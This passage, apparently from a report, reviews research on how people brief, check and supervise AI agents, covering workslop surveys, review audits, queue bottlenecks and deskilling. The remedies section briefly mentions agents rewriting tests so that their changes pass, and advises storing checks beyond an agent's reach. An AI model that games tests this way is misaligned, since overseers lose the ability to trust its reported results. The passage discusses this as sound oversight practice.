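Most other kinds of office work leave no line-by-line record, so the evidence on rework comes mainly from asking people. *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) describes *workslop*, AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to advance a task. The figures come from a survey by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory, summarised in BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*. *Beyond Productivity*, from Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, estimates how much of the time people save with AI goes to corrections. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) includes a staff survey from JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers.

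| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetterUp | 1,150 full-time US desk workers, September 2025 | Whether they had received workslop in the past month, and the time each case took | 40% had received some, at about two hours per case |
| Workday | 3,200 people exposed to AI at work in large organisations, November 2025 | Weekly time saved by their own use of AI, and weekly time spent fixing poor AI output from others | Time spent fixing equalled 37% of time saved |
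| Agarwal and colleagues | 299 JetBrains employees, 2026 | Whether they had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, and the time it cost | 55% had, at an average of 1.6 hours a week |

All three rely on people's own estimates, and none of the researchers inspected the work. Recipients may blame AI for a bad report that a colleague wrote unaided, or fail to recognise AI in a good one.

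Poor work takes time to fix even when the sender didn't use AI, so the two hours per case can't all be attributed to AI. A BetterUp researcher says in AB magazine that a case takes about 20 minutes longer than it would if the sender hadn't used AI. BetterUp calculated a cost of $186 a month per affected employee from the time and salaries that respondents reported, according to Fortune (2025). Counting only the extra 20 minutes would reduce that to roughly $32. Neither figure subtracts the time that the sender saved.

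Workday's 37% compares the time respondents save with the time they lose to other people's output. This makes some sense across a whole company, where one person's shortcut can create repair work for another, but not for an individual, because someone with careless colleagues will have a bad ratio however well they use AI. Yet Workday uses these two quantities to sort individuals into types, and suggests training employees aged 25 to 34 in writing prompts to reduce their burden. If those employees are mostly repairing other people's output, the training should go to the people who produced it.

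The surveys are more convincing on who does the extra work. At JetBrains, 73% of team leads had handled suspected AI material from colleagues, compared with 50% of other staff. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work to the recipient. One objected to colleagues who label a document as AI-generated and ask the reader to verify it, which passes the job of assessing it to someone who hasn't agreed to do it. A company that records only the time saved by the person using the agent will miss this work. *Queue & AI* (2026) therefore recommends that productivity studies include downstream rework.

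### Finding out what went wrong

Suppose the override rate for invoices rises from 4% to 12% in one month. The cause could be the brief, the reviewer, the task or the agent, and each needs a different fix.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Many justified overrides share one reason, and the brief doesn't cover the point | Weak brief | The problem disappears when the same agent gets a better brief |
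| Few overrides, but many defects turn up after acceptance | Weak assessment | The reviewer also misses planted defects |
| Many overrides, few of them justified | Weak assessment, or a preference missing from the brief | A second reviewer accepts the same outputs |
| The agent breaks rules that the brief states clearly | Weak agent | Another agent follows the same brief correctly |
| Several agents fail despite a good brief, or competent reviewers disagree about the right answer | Unsuitable task | Smaller pieces of the job succeed, or a person does it better |

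It makes sense to test the assessment first, because anything calculated from unreliable verdicts is also unreliable. The manager can begin with the overrides, which are few and easy to find. A colleague who doesn't know the verdicts judges the overridden outputs, mixed with some that the reviewer accepted. For the two reviewers above, the colleague would find 36 of A's 40 overrides justified, and 8 of B's 40.

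Finding the defects that reviewers missed requires auditing the work they accepted, and *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes a blind, independent audit of finished work. Suppose the auditor examines 200 randomly chosen outputs from the 960 that each reviewer accepted, and finds 13 defects for A and 19 for B. This suggests that A missed about 62 defects in total and B about 91. Allowing for chance, A catches between 27% and 55% of defects and B between 6% and 13%, so the audit clearly separates them. Small audits are less informative. If an audit of 30 accepted outputs finds no defects, the true defect rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at the usual 95% confidence.

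Planted defects require fewer checks, because the manager already knows where they are. For the invoices, someone could delete a row from a copy of the table, relabel a credit note as a duplicate, or apply the wrong exchange rate, and see what the reviewer catches. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends doing this periodically to test whether people are still checking. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) similarly propose that AI developers measure the share of planted flaws that all review misses.

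Lijo warns that scores on planted defects can overstate how well people detect real ones. A crude planted error is easier to spot than a plausible guess about exchange rates, so the manager should copy the kinds of defect that audits have found. Planting many defects can also raise the score, because people miss fewer defects when they are less rare. Somebody must keep a list of the planted defects and remove any that the reviewer misses before the table is used.

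If the assessment holds up, the next step is to look at why the reviewer overrode the agent. The reviewer can choose each reason from a short list: the agent broke a written rule, the brief didn't cover the case, the requirement changed, or the reviewer preferred something else. If most of the extra overrides involve foreign invoices that the brief didn't cover, it probably needs a line about exchange rates. A colleague should check some of the recorded reasons against the brief, since a reviewer who also wrote the brief may prefer to blame the agent.

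The log should also show how much review each output received. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends recording whether and how a person reviewed each output, how severe any defects were, and whether they were found during review, afterwards or once the output was in use. A rise in recorded defects suggests worse output only if the amount of checking stayed the same, because more checking can also find more defects.

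To tell whether a failure came from a weak agent, a weak brief or an unsuitable task, the analyst can change one thing at a time, first giving the same brief and a copy of the same folder to a second agent. If the second agent succeeds, the first was probably the problem, though a single success may be luck. If both fail in the same way, the analyst can improve the brief and try again. If they still fail, the task may be unsuitable in its present form.

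This is harder when the person and the agent exchanged many messages. An old reply such as "don't save that yet" makes no sense if the new agent hasn't tried to save anything. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) addresses this with a simulated user, based on the real user's goals in a recorded session and the conditions under which they raised them. In replays of 58 coding tasks with five models, the best model depended on how the users had specified what they wanted. An agent can therefore look weak because it is poorly suited to one person's way of giving instructions. When 16 people read replays of their own sessions with three agents, 14 changed how they ranked the agents.

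In about half of the replays that Kim and colleagues examined, the simulated user asked for extra work that the real user had never requested. An analyst can use a replay to pick which agent or brief to try next, but should confirm the choice on real invoices.

### Ranking people by these figures

Companies have already tried ranking staff by how much AI they use, which is easy to measure. Providers bill for AI in *tokens*, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, so a company automatically has a record of how many each employee uses. Agarwal and colleagues report that an employee at Meta built a dashboard on which coworkers competed to be the top user, and that Salesforce set minimum monthly targets for AI spending.

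A five-week study of 404 JetBrains engineers tested what token use measures. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users (at the 90th percentile) used between 39 and 240 times as many tokens as light users (at the 10th). The study shows that token use is a poor measure of output, and the researchers recommend using it at most to account for resources. The study can't show that the extra tokens were wasted, because commits leave out design, research and much other useful work.

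Ranking by overrides would probably work even worse, because reviewers control the number directly. They can approve more if managers reward a low override rate, or change wording that was fine if managers reward a high one. Rewarding little rework discourages people from reporting it, and rewarding speed favours those who don't check. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI-written draft. One checks it against the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and approves it in six minutes without overriding anything, leaving both errors in.

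Even the share of planted defects caught is a poor basis for ranking reviewers. Suppose ten equally good reviewers each catch half of all defects in the long run, and each receives 20 planted ones over three months. By luck alone, the best of the ten would typically catch about 67% and the worst about 33%. Once pay depends on the result, reviewers also have a reason to learn to recognize planted defects and warn one another about them.

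People's jobs also differ. A manager who trusts A more than B will probably give A the messy suppliers and the new agent, which will increase A's overrides and rework. A fair comparison would require assigning similar outputs to people at random, which few departments could do for long.

The figures are safer to use for improving the work. The department can report the team's results on planted defects, show each reviewer privately which ones they missed, and check whether the brief or the time available caused the misses before concluding that the reviewer lacks skill. Even a skilled reviewer would have a poor record with five minutes per table and no authority to delay the month's accounts.

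## How much checking is worth its cost, and why does review become a bottleneck?

Five minutes is too little time to check a reconciliation, but a check that takes two days costs as much as doing the job by hand. For a single output, a check is worth doing when

chance of a defect × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check.

Suppose that 5% of an agent's payment files contain a defect, a reviewer finds 60% of defects, and each defect found saves the company $2,000. Checking a file saves 0.05 × 0.60 × $2,000 = $60 on average, so the check is worth doing if the reviewer's time costs $40. If the reviewer finds only 30% of defects, the check saves $30 per file, which is less than it costs. The reviewer must find 40% of defects for the check to break even. For comparison, participants in the programming experiment with silent defects fixed 39%.

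False alarms add to the cost. If the better reviewer also wrongly flags a quarter of the good files, and sorting out each false alarm costs $100, that adds about $24 per file. This brings the total cost to $64, so this check isn't worth its cost either.

A second reviewer usually adds less than the first. Once the first has removed 60% of the defects, about 2% of the files that passed are still defective, so an equally good second check costs another $40 and saves about $25. The actual saving is probably smaller, because the remaining defects are probably harder to find.

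But a check can be worth much more if the agent would otherwise repeat the mistake. Suppose a wrong exchange rate would cost $2,000 a month for a year before anyone noticed. Finding it in the first month avoids up to $24,000, and the expected saving rises from $60 to $720. Checking is therefore most valuable when the job, the brief or the agent is new.

### When the worker decides how much to check

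The $2,000 is the company's loss, but the person who decides how carefully to check is usually the analyst, who bears only a small part of it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model what follows from this difference. In their model, a worker chooses whether to delegate a task to an AI and how much effort to spend verifying the result. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task by hand. The chance of success is

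(1 − x)w + x[a + (1 − a)cw],

where x is the probability that the worker delegates, w is the chance that the worker succeeds by hand, a is the chance that the AI succeeds, and c is the chance that the worker catches an AI error. More effort raises c, but by less and less.

The worker gains from success, loses from failure and bears the full burden of the effort, including any rework. The employer usually has more to gain and lose, but bears only part of that burden. The employer rewards results and doesn't control how the worker gets them. Huang and colleagues define *worker quality* as the value to the employer of whatever the worker chooses to do.

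For a given amount of checking, the worker's payoff rises or falls linearly with how much they delegate, so the best choice is to delegate always or never. The worker therefore has three options: work by hand, delegate and check the output, or delegate without checking.

The table uses the paper's illustrative values. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The employer gains 14 and loses 12, and bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. Higher checking ability means catching more errors with the same effort.

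| Effort by hand | Checking ability | What the worker does | Success rate | Value to employer before AI | Value with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | Delegates without checking | 65% | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 1.00 | Delegates and catches 59% of AI errors | 80% | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | Works by hand | 75% | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 1.25 | 0.26 | Delegates and catches 23% of AI errors | 71% | 7.1 | 6.3 |

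The first two workers were equally valuable before AI. With AI, the weak checker gives up ten percentage points of success to save all the effort, which benefits the worker but hurts the employer. The strong checker becomes more valuable than before. Huang and colleagues call this widening gap in value *verification amplification*.

The last two workers are almost identical, but the slightly better checker is worth less to the employer. The extra ability is just enough to make delegating worthwhile for the worker. The worker's own payoff hardly changes, but the success rate falls from 75% to 71%. A better AI can also reduce the value to the employer. With a checking ability of 0.10, the faster worker would work by hand if the AI succeeded 65% of the time but would delegate without checking if it succeeded 68% of the time, and the value to the employer would fall from 7.1 to 5.7.

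These results depend on the assumption that workers know how good they and the AI are and choose what is best for themselves. Huang and colleagues also assume that all tasks are equally hard, that each gets one round of checking, that workers never reject a correct output, and that seeing the AI's wrong answer doesn't influence workers when they redo the task. Mistaken beliefs can make things worse, since a worker who overestimates the AI delegates more. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that rises with the share of work delegated, the sudden switch becomes gradual, but some workers still lose value.

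Huang and colleagues also fit the model to records from one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases. A reading counted as a success if it matched the experts on all 14 findings. The clinician succeeded in 17 cases alone and 15 with the AI, while the AI alone succeeded in 14. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI. The difference of two cases could easily be chance, though it could also be a sign of weak checking, and the researchers present the exercise as an illustration, not a test.

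An employer could respond by rewarding correct results more generously or by paying for the checking itself. Paying for checks works only if the employer can tell a useful check from a generic one. Otherwise the analyst gets paid for rerunning the supplied example.

### How a queue forms

So far the reviewer has had time for every output. Suppose now that one reviewer can clear ten outputs a day. If they arrive at random times and the reviews vary randomly in length, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from arrival to verdict:

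average time in days = 1 ÷ (outputs the reviewer can clear per day − outputs arriving per day).

| Outputs arriving per day | Average time to a verdict | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 20 | No stable average | Grows by about 10 a day |

Increasing the load from 8 outputs a day to 9.5 adds 19% more work but makes the wait four times as long. The reviewer can't use a quiet morning to review work that hasn't arrived, and with almost no spare capacity, they need days to clear the backlog from a busy afternoon. At 20 a day, the backlog keeps growing. After ten working days, about 100 outputs are waiting, and a new one waits about ten days for review.

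The formula assumes independent arrivals at a steady average rate, exponentially distributed review times, and one reviewer who takes outputs in order. If outputs arrived at even intervals and every review took exactly a tenth of a day, nothing would wait even at 9.5 a day. Agents can increase the variation, for example by delivering a whole night's work at nine in the morning. At 20 a day, the backlog would grow even with perfectly regular arrivals and reviews, because the reviewer can finish only 10.

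Rework adds to the queue too. If the reviewer sends back 10% of the outputs and each returns for another review, the average time at 8 new outputs a day doubles from half a day to a full day. At 9.5 new outputs a day, the queue now grows without limit, because the reviewer can approve only nine a day. A department that improves its briefs can shorten the queue without reviewing any faster, because fewer outputs are sent back.

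### Is review really what holds work back?

The most direct evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in merged *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they join the main code. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with other developers in the same months, and attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to individual AI use. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once and may have other causes.

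The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is good evidence that careful human review was scarce. Among changes that got a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the increase, 114 hours at the peak and still 73 hours in 2026.

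But review didn't stop the company from doubling its output, because it let more changes skip human review. A short queue can mean that reviewers are keeping up or that changes are skipping review. *On Autopilot?*, a 2026 study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review, and that contributors who didn't own the code got faster approval than core members.

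The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, changes that undo an earlier change, did not rise at He and colleagues' company. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but someone has to notice a defect before they can revert it. A steady share of a much larger volume also means many more reverts in total. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) summarises worse results from Faros AI's data on 22,000 developers. As teams adopted more AI, incidents per pull request more than tripled, the median review took over five times as long, and merges without any review rose by 31%. Osmani points out that Faros sells to companies with this problem, but incident counts may capture harm that revert counts miss.

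Review can decline for reasons other than a shortage of reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. A second person reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traceable AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with it. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among people running whole fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% before agents were in use, so some of them apparently never sought much review.

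*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how AI tools affect both the writing and the release of software. It compares more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with similar developers from a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to independent agents, led developers to make 180% more commits (saved code changes) and work on 50% more projects, but to produce only 30% more *releases*, which are versions packaged for users.

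They explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. Their estimates imply that extra code is a poor substitute for that effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (below 1, the two are complements, so adding more of one has limited use without more of the other). Suppose a 1% increase in code raises the next stage's output by 0.5%. If people put in the same effort as before, doubling the code then raises that output by about 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by no more than 26%.

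This is consistent with people limiting the output, but it doesn't show that reviewers in particular do. Demirer and colleagues infer the bottleneck from the shrinking gains and don't measure waiting time. The gains may also shrink because developers start more experiments that they never intend to release. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* attributes the bottleneck to product decisions, design reviews, quality testing, compliance and release processes, only some of which involve checking the agent's work. The constraint may also lie outside the company, since Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in four app marketplaces but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch.

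Some scientists report a similar build-up. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. In the same survey, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey recruited through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users.

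Much of this backlog is work that needs a laboratory rather than a reviewer. In Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), nearly a quarter of the scientists said that physical experiments or data collection held them back. In fields that depend on experiments, the experiment is also how scientists check the AI's prediction. A biologist has to build a protein to find out whether it works as predicted, whereas a mathematician can check a proof without a laboratory.

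A longer list of hypotheses also isn't necessarily a problem. Codreanu and colleagues didn't measure the hypotheses' quality, and a scientist can ignore a weak one without harm, whereas an unreviewed payment file may delay a supplier's payment. Time spent checking is a clearer sign of a burden. Among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time verifying its output.

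### Six ways to relieve the reviewer

Suppose the department's agents produce 400 outputs in 20 working days, and 20 are defective. The reviewer has time to check 200 properly and finds 60% of the defects in those. The table shows how many defects would get through on average under different arrangements. The assumptions are invented, so the comparison between arrangements matters more than the exact numbers.

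| Arrangement | Extra assumption | Defects that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Check a random half | None | 14 |
| Check everything in half the time | A hurried check finds 30% | 14 |
| Check a random tenth | None | About 19 |
| Check the riskier half | It contains 18 of the 20 defects | About 9 |
| Run automatic tests, then check a random half | The tests find 40% | About 8 |
| Use an AI reviewer, then check a random half | The AI finds 50%, and the person still finds 60% of the rest | 7 |
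| Produce only 200 outputs and check them all | The defect rate stays the same | 4 |

**Smaller units of work** are easier to read properly. Osmani, who maintains popular open-source projects, tells agents to make small changes because reviewers tend to reject a huge one outright or approve it unread. Whether splitting work saves time depends on how long each review takes to set up. If a reviewer needs five minutes to find the right documents and 40 to read the output, one review takes 45 minutes. Splitting the output into eight pieces raises the total to 80 minutes if the reviewer has to find the documents each time. Splitting can also lead to errors that are invisible in any one piece. If two batches each contain an invoice matched to the same order, both will look correct when reviewed separately.

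**Sorting by risk** lets reviewers spend their time where a defect is most likely or would do the most damage. Osmani would give a settings change an automatic check and a glance, but would send a change to a payment system through tests, two AI reviewers, a security check and the person responsible for that system. Osmani has agents sort incoming pull requests into those that look safe, need work or carry high risk, but makes the final decision personally.

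An important output can look trivial. A new bank account number for a supplier is a one-line change, so a sorter that goes by length would put it in the low-risk group. The reviewer should therefore still check a few outputs from that group every week.

**Automatic tests** cost so little that they can save money even if they find few defects. With a 5% defect rate and a $2,000 loss per defect, a test that costs 50 cents per output and raises no false alarms needs to find only one defect in 200 to break even. Combining the tests in the table with sorting by risk would leave between five and six defects instead of eight. In programming, however, an agent may change what the program does and then rewrite the test so that it passes. Osmani therefore advises reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code. For invoices, the completeness check should be stored where the agent can't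 edit it.

**AI reviewers** can read everything and don't get tired, but they may miss the same defects as the agent that did the work, especially if both run on related models. The defects they miss may also be mostly ones that people find hard to spot. If the person in the table found only 20% of what the AI reviewer missed, nine defects would get through instead of seven.

Osmani recommends using two different AI reviewers for high-stakes work, citing an engineer who ran four of them on 146 pull requests. They flagged 617 places in the code, and 93.4% of those were flagged by only one tool. This could mean that each tool is good at finding different defects, as Osmani believes, or that many of the flags were false alarms, and it is hard to tell which without knowing how many were correct. Reading all 617 at three minutes each would take about 31 hours, so adding AI reviewers can lengthen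 the review queue they were meant to shorten. At He and colleagues' company, AI review also replaced part of the human review.

**Sampling** frees most of the reviewer's time but misses most defects, so it is more useful for deciding whether to check everything than for catching defects. If a check costs $40 and has a 60% chance of finding a defect that would cost $2,000, checking every output pays only when more than 3.3% of outputs are defective. A small sample can mislead, though. If 5% of outputs are defective, a reviewer who checks 40 of them with the same 60% detection rate has about a 30% chance of finding no defects.

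**Limits on work in progress** stop agents from starting new jobs while too many outputs are waiting for review. With a limit of ten outputs and a reviewer who clears ten a day, nothing waits much longer than a day. The limit leaves 200 jobs undone, though, even if it looks like the best remedy in the table. It also gives people a reason to approve an output just to free a place, or to bundle five jobs into an output that counts as one.

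Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on what the postponed jobs are worth. An unchecked output has an expected loss of 5% × $2,000 = $100. A check costs $40 and reduces the expected loss to $40, for a total of $80. If a finished job is worth $90 to the company, it should wait until the reviewer has time. If it is worth $500 and would lose that value by waiting, the company should release it unchecked, provided that $2,000 is an accurate average that includes occasional disasters.

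## Can these skills be taught, and do they fade?

A company with overloaded reviewers could train more reviewers. People seem to learn to write good instructions largely by using AI, but there is little evidence that they learn to check results the same way. Handing work to agents also removes some of the practice that taught people to judge that work.

### What people learn by themselves

Anthropic's *Getting good at Claude* draws on more than 50,000 conversations in Claude's chat product, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and looks for the same 11 behaviours as the AI Fluency Index. People who had used Claude longer gave examples more often, chose the style of interaction more deliberately and more clearly described the tone they wanted. These behaviours all belong to what Dakan and Feller call description. Discernment, which is evaluating what the AI produces, didn't increase with length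 of use or familiarity with the product's features.

Anthropic publishes no figures for either finding. It acknowledges that experienced users may check more outside the conversation. But researchers could see such checks in the programming experiment with silent defects, where people with more experience of agents did not do detectably better.

The likely reason is that people get faster feedback on their instructions than on their checking. A vague brief often produces a visibly wrong result within minutes, so the writer can try again, but someone who misses a silent defect may not hear about it for months, if ever. Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, based on interviews with 129 people who had signed up for its courses, fits this explanation. It collected 18 accounts of errors that slipped through, and half of the people who gave them had changed how they work. Some now make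 Claude quote its source before it recommends anything, and others approve each step of a long task. These are self-reports from keen users, and they don't show whether the new habits catch more errors.

The 62 people who named something that made checking hard most often cited a lack of subject knowledge. Anthropic had expected the most common answer to be time pressure. If an analyst doesn't know how credit notes work, a course on using AI can't fill that gap.

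Anthropic recommends teaching people to state the goal first when they work with agents, because users who do this also tend to specify formats and break down tasks better. It also recommends ending every lesson with a question about the result, such as what would make it wrong. The advice is sensible, but it is based on correlations, and Anthropic reports no test of the curriculum.

### Controlled tests of training

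Few controlled studies have trained people to brief, verify or supervise AI, and most of the relevant ones tested something slightly different.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, 2026) randomly assigned 758 knowledge workers to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of prompt engineering. When the tasks suited the AI, workers who had it finished 12.2% more of them and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. On a managerial task chosen to exceed the AI's abilities, they were 19% less likely to find a correct solution. These figures combine the two AI groups, so they don't isolate the overview's effect.

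A trial with patent lawyers lasted much longer. Its registration, Autor (2025), *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes a control group that worked as usual and a treatment group that received an AI drafting tool and training to use it. Both groups did test tasks near the start and three months later. The Signal, a newsletter, reports that 133 lawyers at 11 US firms took part, and that the treatment group did 0.32 standard deviations better than the control group on a final test without AI. That gain would move an average lawyer to about the 63rd percentile. But the treatment group got the training, the tool and three months of practice together, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the training.

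Training may also fail to protect people from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, includes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy. To find out whether the training helped, researchers would have to give the same advice to untrained physicians.

The most encouraging result on verification comes from the silent-defect experiment, where performance improved after feedback, but the second round was held too soon after the first to show whether the improvement lasted.

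The wording of feedback probably matters too. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), the odds that a student revised their work were about three times as high after specific directions as after prompts that only asked them to reflect. A trainee reviewer may learn more from "open the document behind every duplicate" than from "think about what could be wrong".

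### The ironies of automation

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". A machine does the routine work, while a person watches it and takes over when it fails. But doing the routine work kept the person competent to take over. The failures that reach the person also tend to be unusual, so they demand more skill than the routine work did.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this to AI agents and describes two kinds of loss. People lose skill over months or years, so an analyst who hasn't reconciled an account for two years may have forgotten how to treat a credit note. They also lose *situation awareness*, their grasp of what is happening and what it implies, during a single job. Even an analyst who reconciled an account yesterday may not know which rule the agent has applied to the first 150 invoices. Practice helps with forgotten skills,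 but the analyst can recover awareness only from good records of what the agent has done.

The paper also warns of a feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to evaluate and train their systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely. The risk is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it.

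It proposes remedies for both developers and employers:

- Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- Before a high-stakes approval, the system asks what assumption the approval rests on.
- People regularly do the underlying work without AI, and rotate between assisted and unassisted tasks.
- Employers schedule breaks and stop rewarding reviewers for the volume they approve.
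- Nobody approves output from which they personally benefit.
- Employers watch for signs of fading attention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.

The paper notes that the last of these is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance. Most of the remedies come from research on other kinds of automation, and a few are new proposals. As a position paper, it doesn't test the remedies on people who supervise agents.

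The paper considers an objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It argues in reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person is expected to authorise. This difference is real, but it doesn't establish how much skill people lose.

### Do experienced people get worse?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports on Polish doctors who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies before they received an AI system that pointed out likely adenomas. They could use it only on some days. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after.

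Sánchez treats this result as tentative evidence that needs confirming, because other changes between the two periods, such as different patients, could explain it.

A later Norwegian trial found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

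| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the estimate is consistent with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. The trial is evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The doctors also gained experience during the study, which could hide some loss, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

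The two studies may also have measured different things. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, so they may have paid less attention on days without it but kept their skills. Pedersen and colleagues removed the AI completely, which gave doctors time to readjust. The distinction hardly matters to a patient seen on a day without AI, but a lapse of attention should be much easier to reverse than a lost skill.

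A 2018 study is closer to the invoice job, though it predates AI agents. Lenharo reports that the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and others studied accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The case shows that accountants can lose skills after ten years without practice, but not how quickly the loss begins.

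### Learning something new with AI

People can also fail to acquire a skill, which The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes from losing one they had. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and a random half could use an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

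The AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill that reviewers particularly need. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted participants by how they used the AI. Anthropic, where the study took place, reports the results for each pattern of use.

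| Way of using the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
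| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who worked without AI. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so engineers who learn quickly may simply have asked more questions. The quiz also came straight after the task, and the AI was a chat assistant rather than an agent.

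In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. Students with the agent built a more accurate game in less time but understood their own code much less well (by more than 0.8 standard deviations). Among students with the agent, weaker programmers produced code as accurate as that of stronger programmers but understood it less well. A manager therefore couldn't have told from the finished games alone which students were ready to review such code.

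All the students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, because they started from a better game. Among students whose first games were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. This comparison is less reliable, because students who got equally far without an agent were probably more able in ways that the background test missed.

The harm extends beyond programming. In trials with 1,222 people, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) found that people who had used AI for tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension later did worse without it and gave up more often. Fan reports that the harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Fan also describes a study of 120 people in which those given unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points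 lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who studied by traditional methods.

### The case that AI speeds up learning

Other experiments had the opposite result. In Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it under supervision. Those with access to AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a knowledge test taken without it, and most of the advantage remained a week later. According to Fan, the gains were concentrated among students who asked for explanations. Students who had the AI write text lost their gains once they lost access to the AI.

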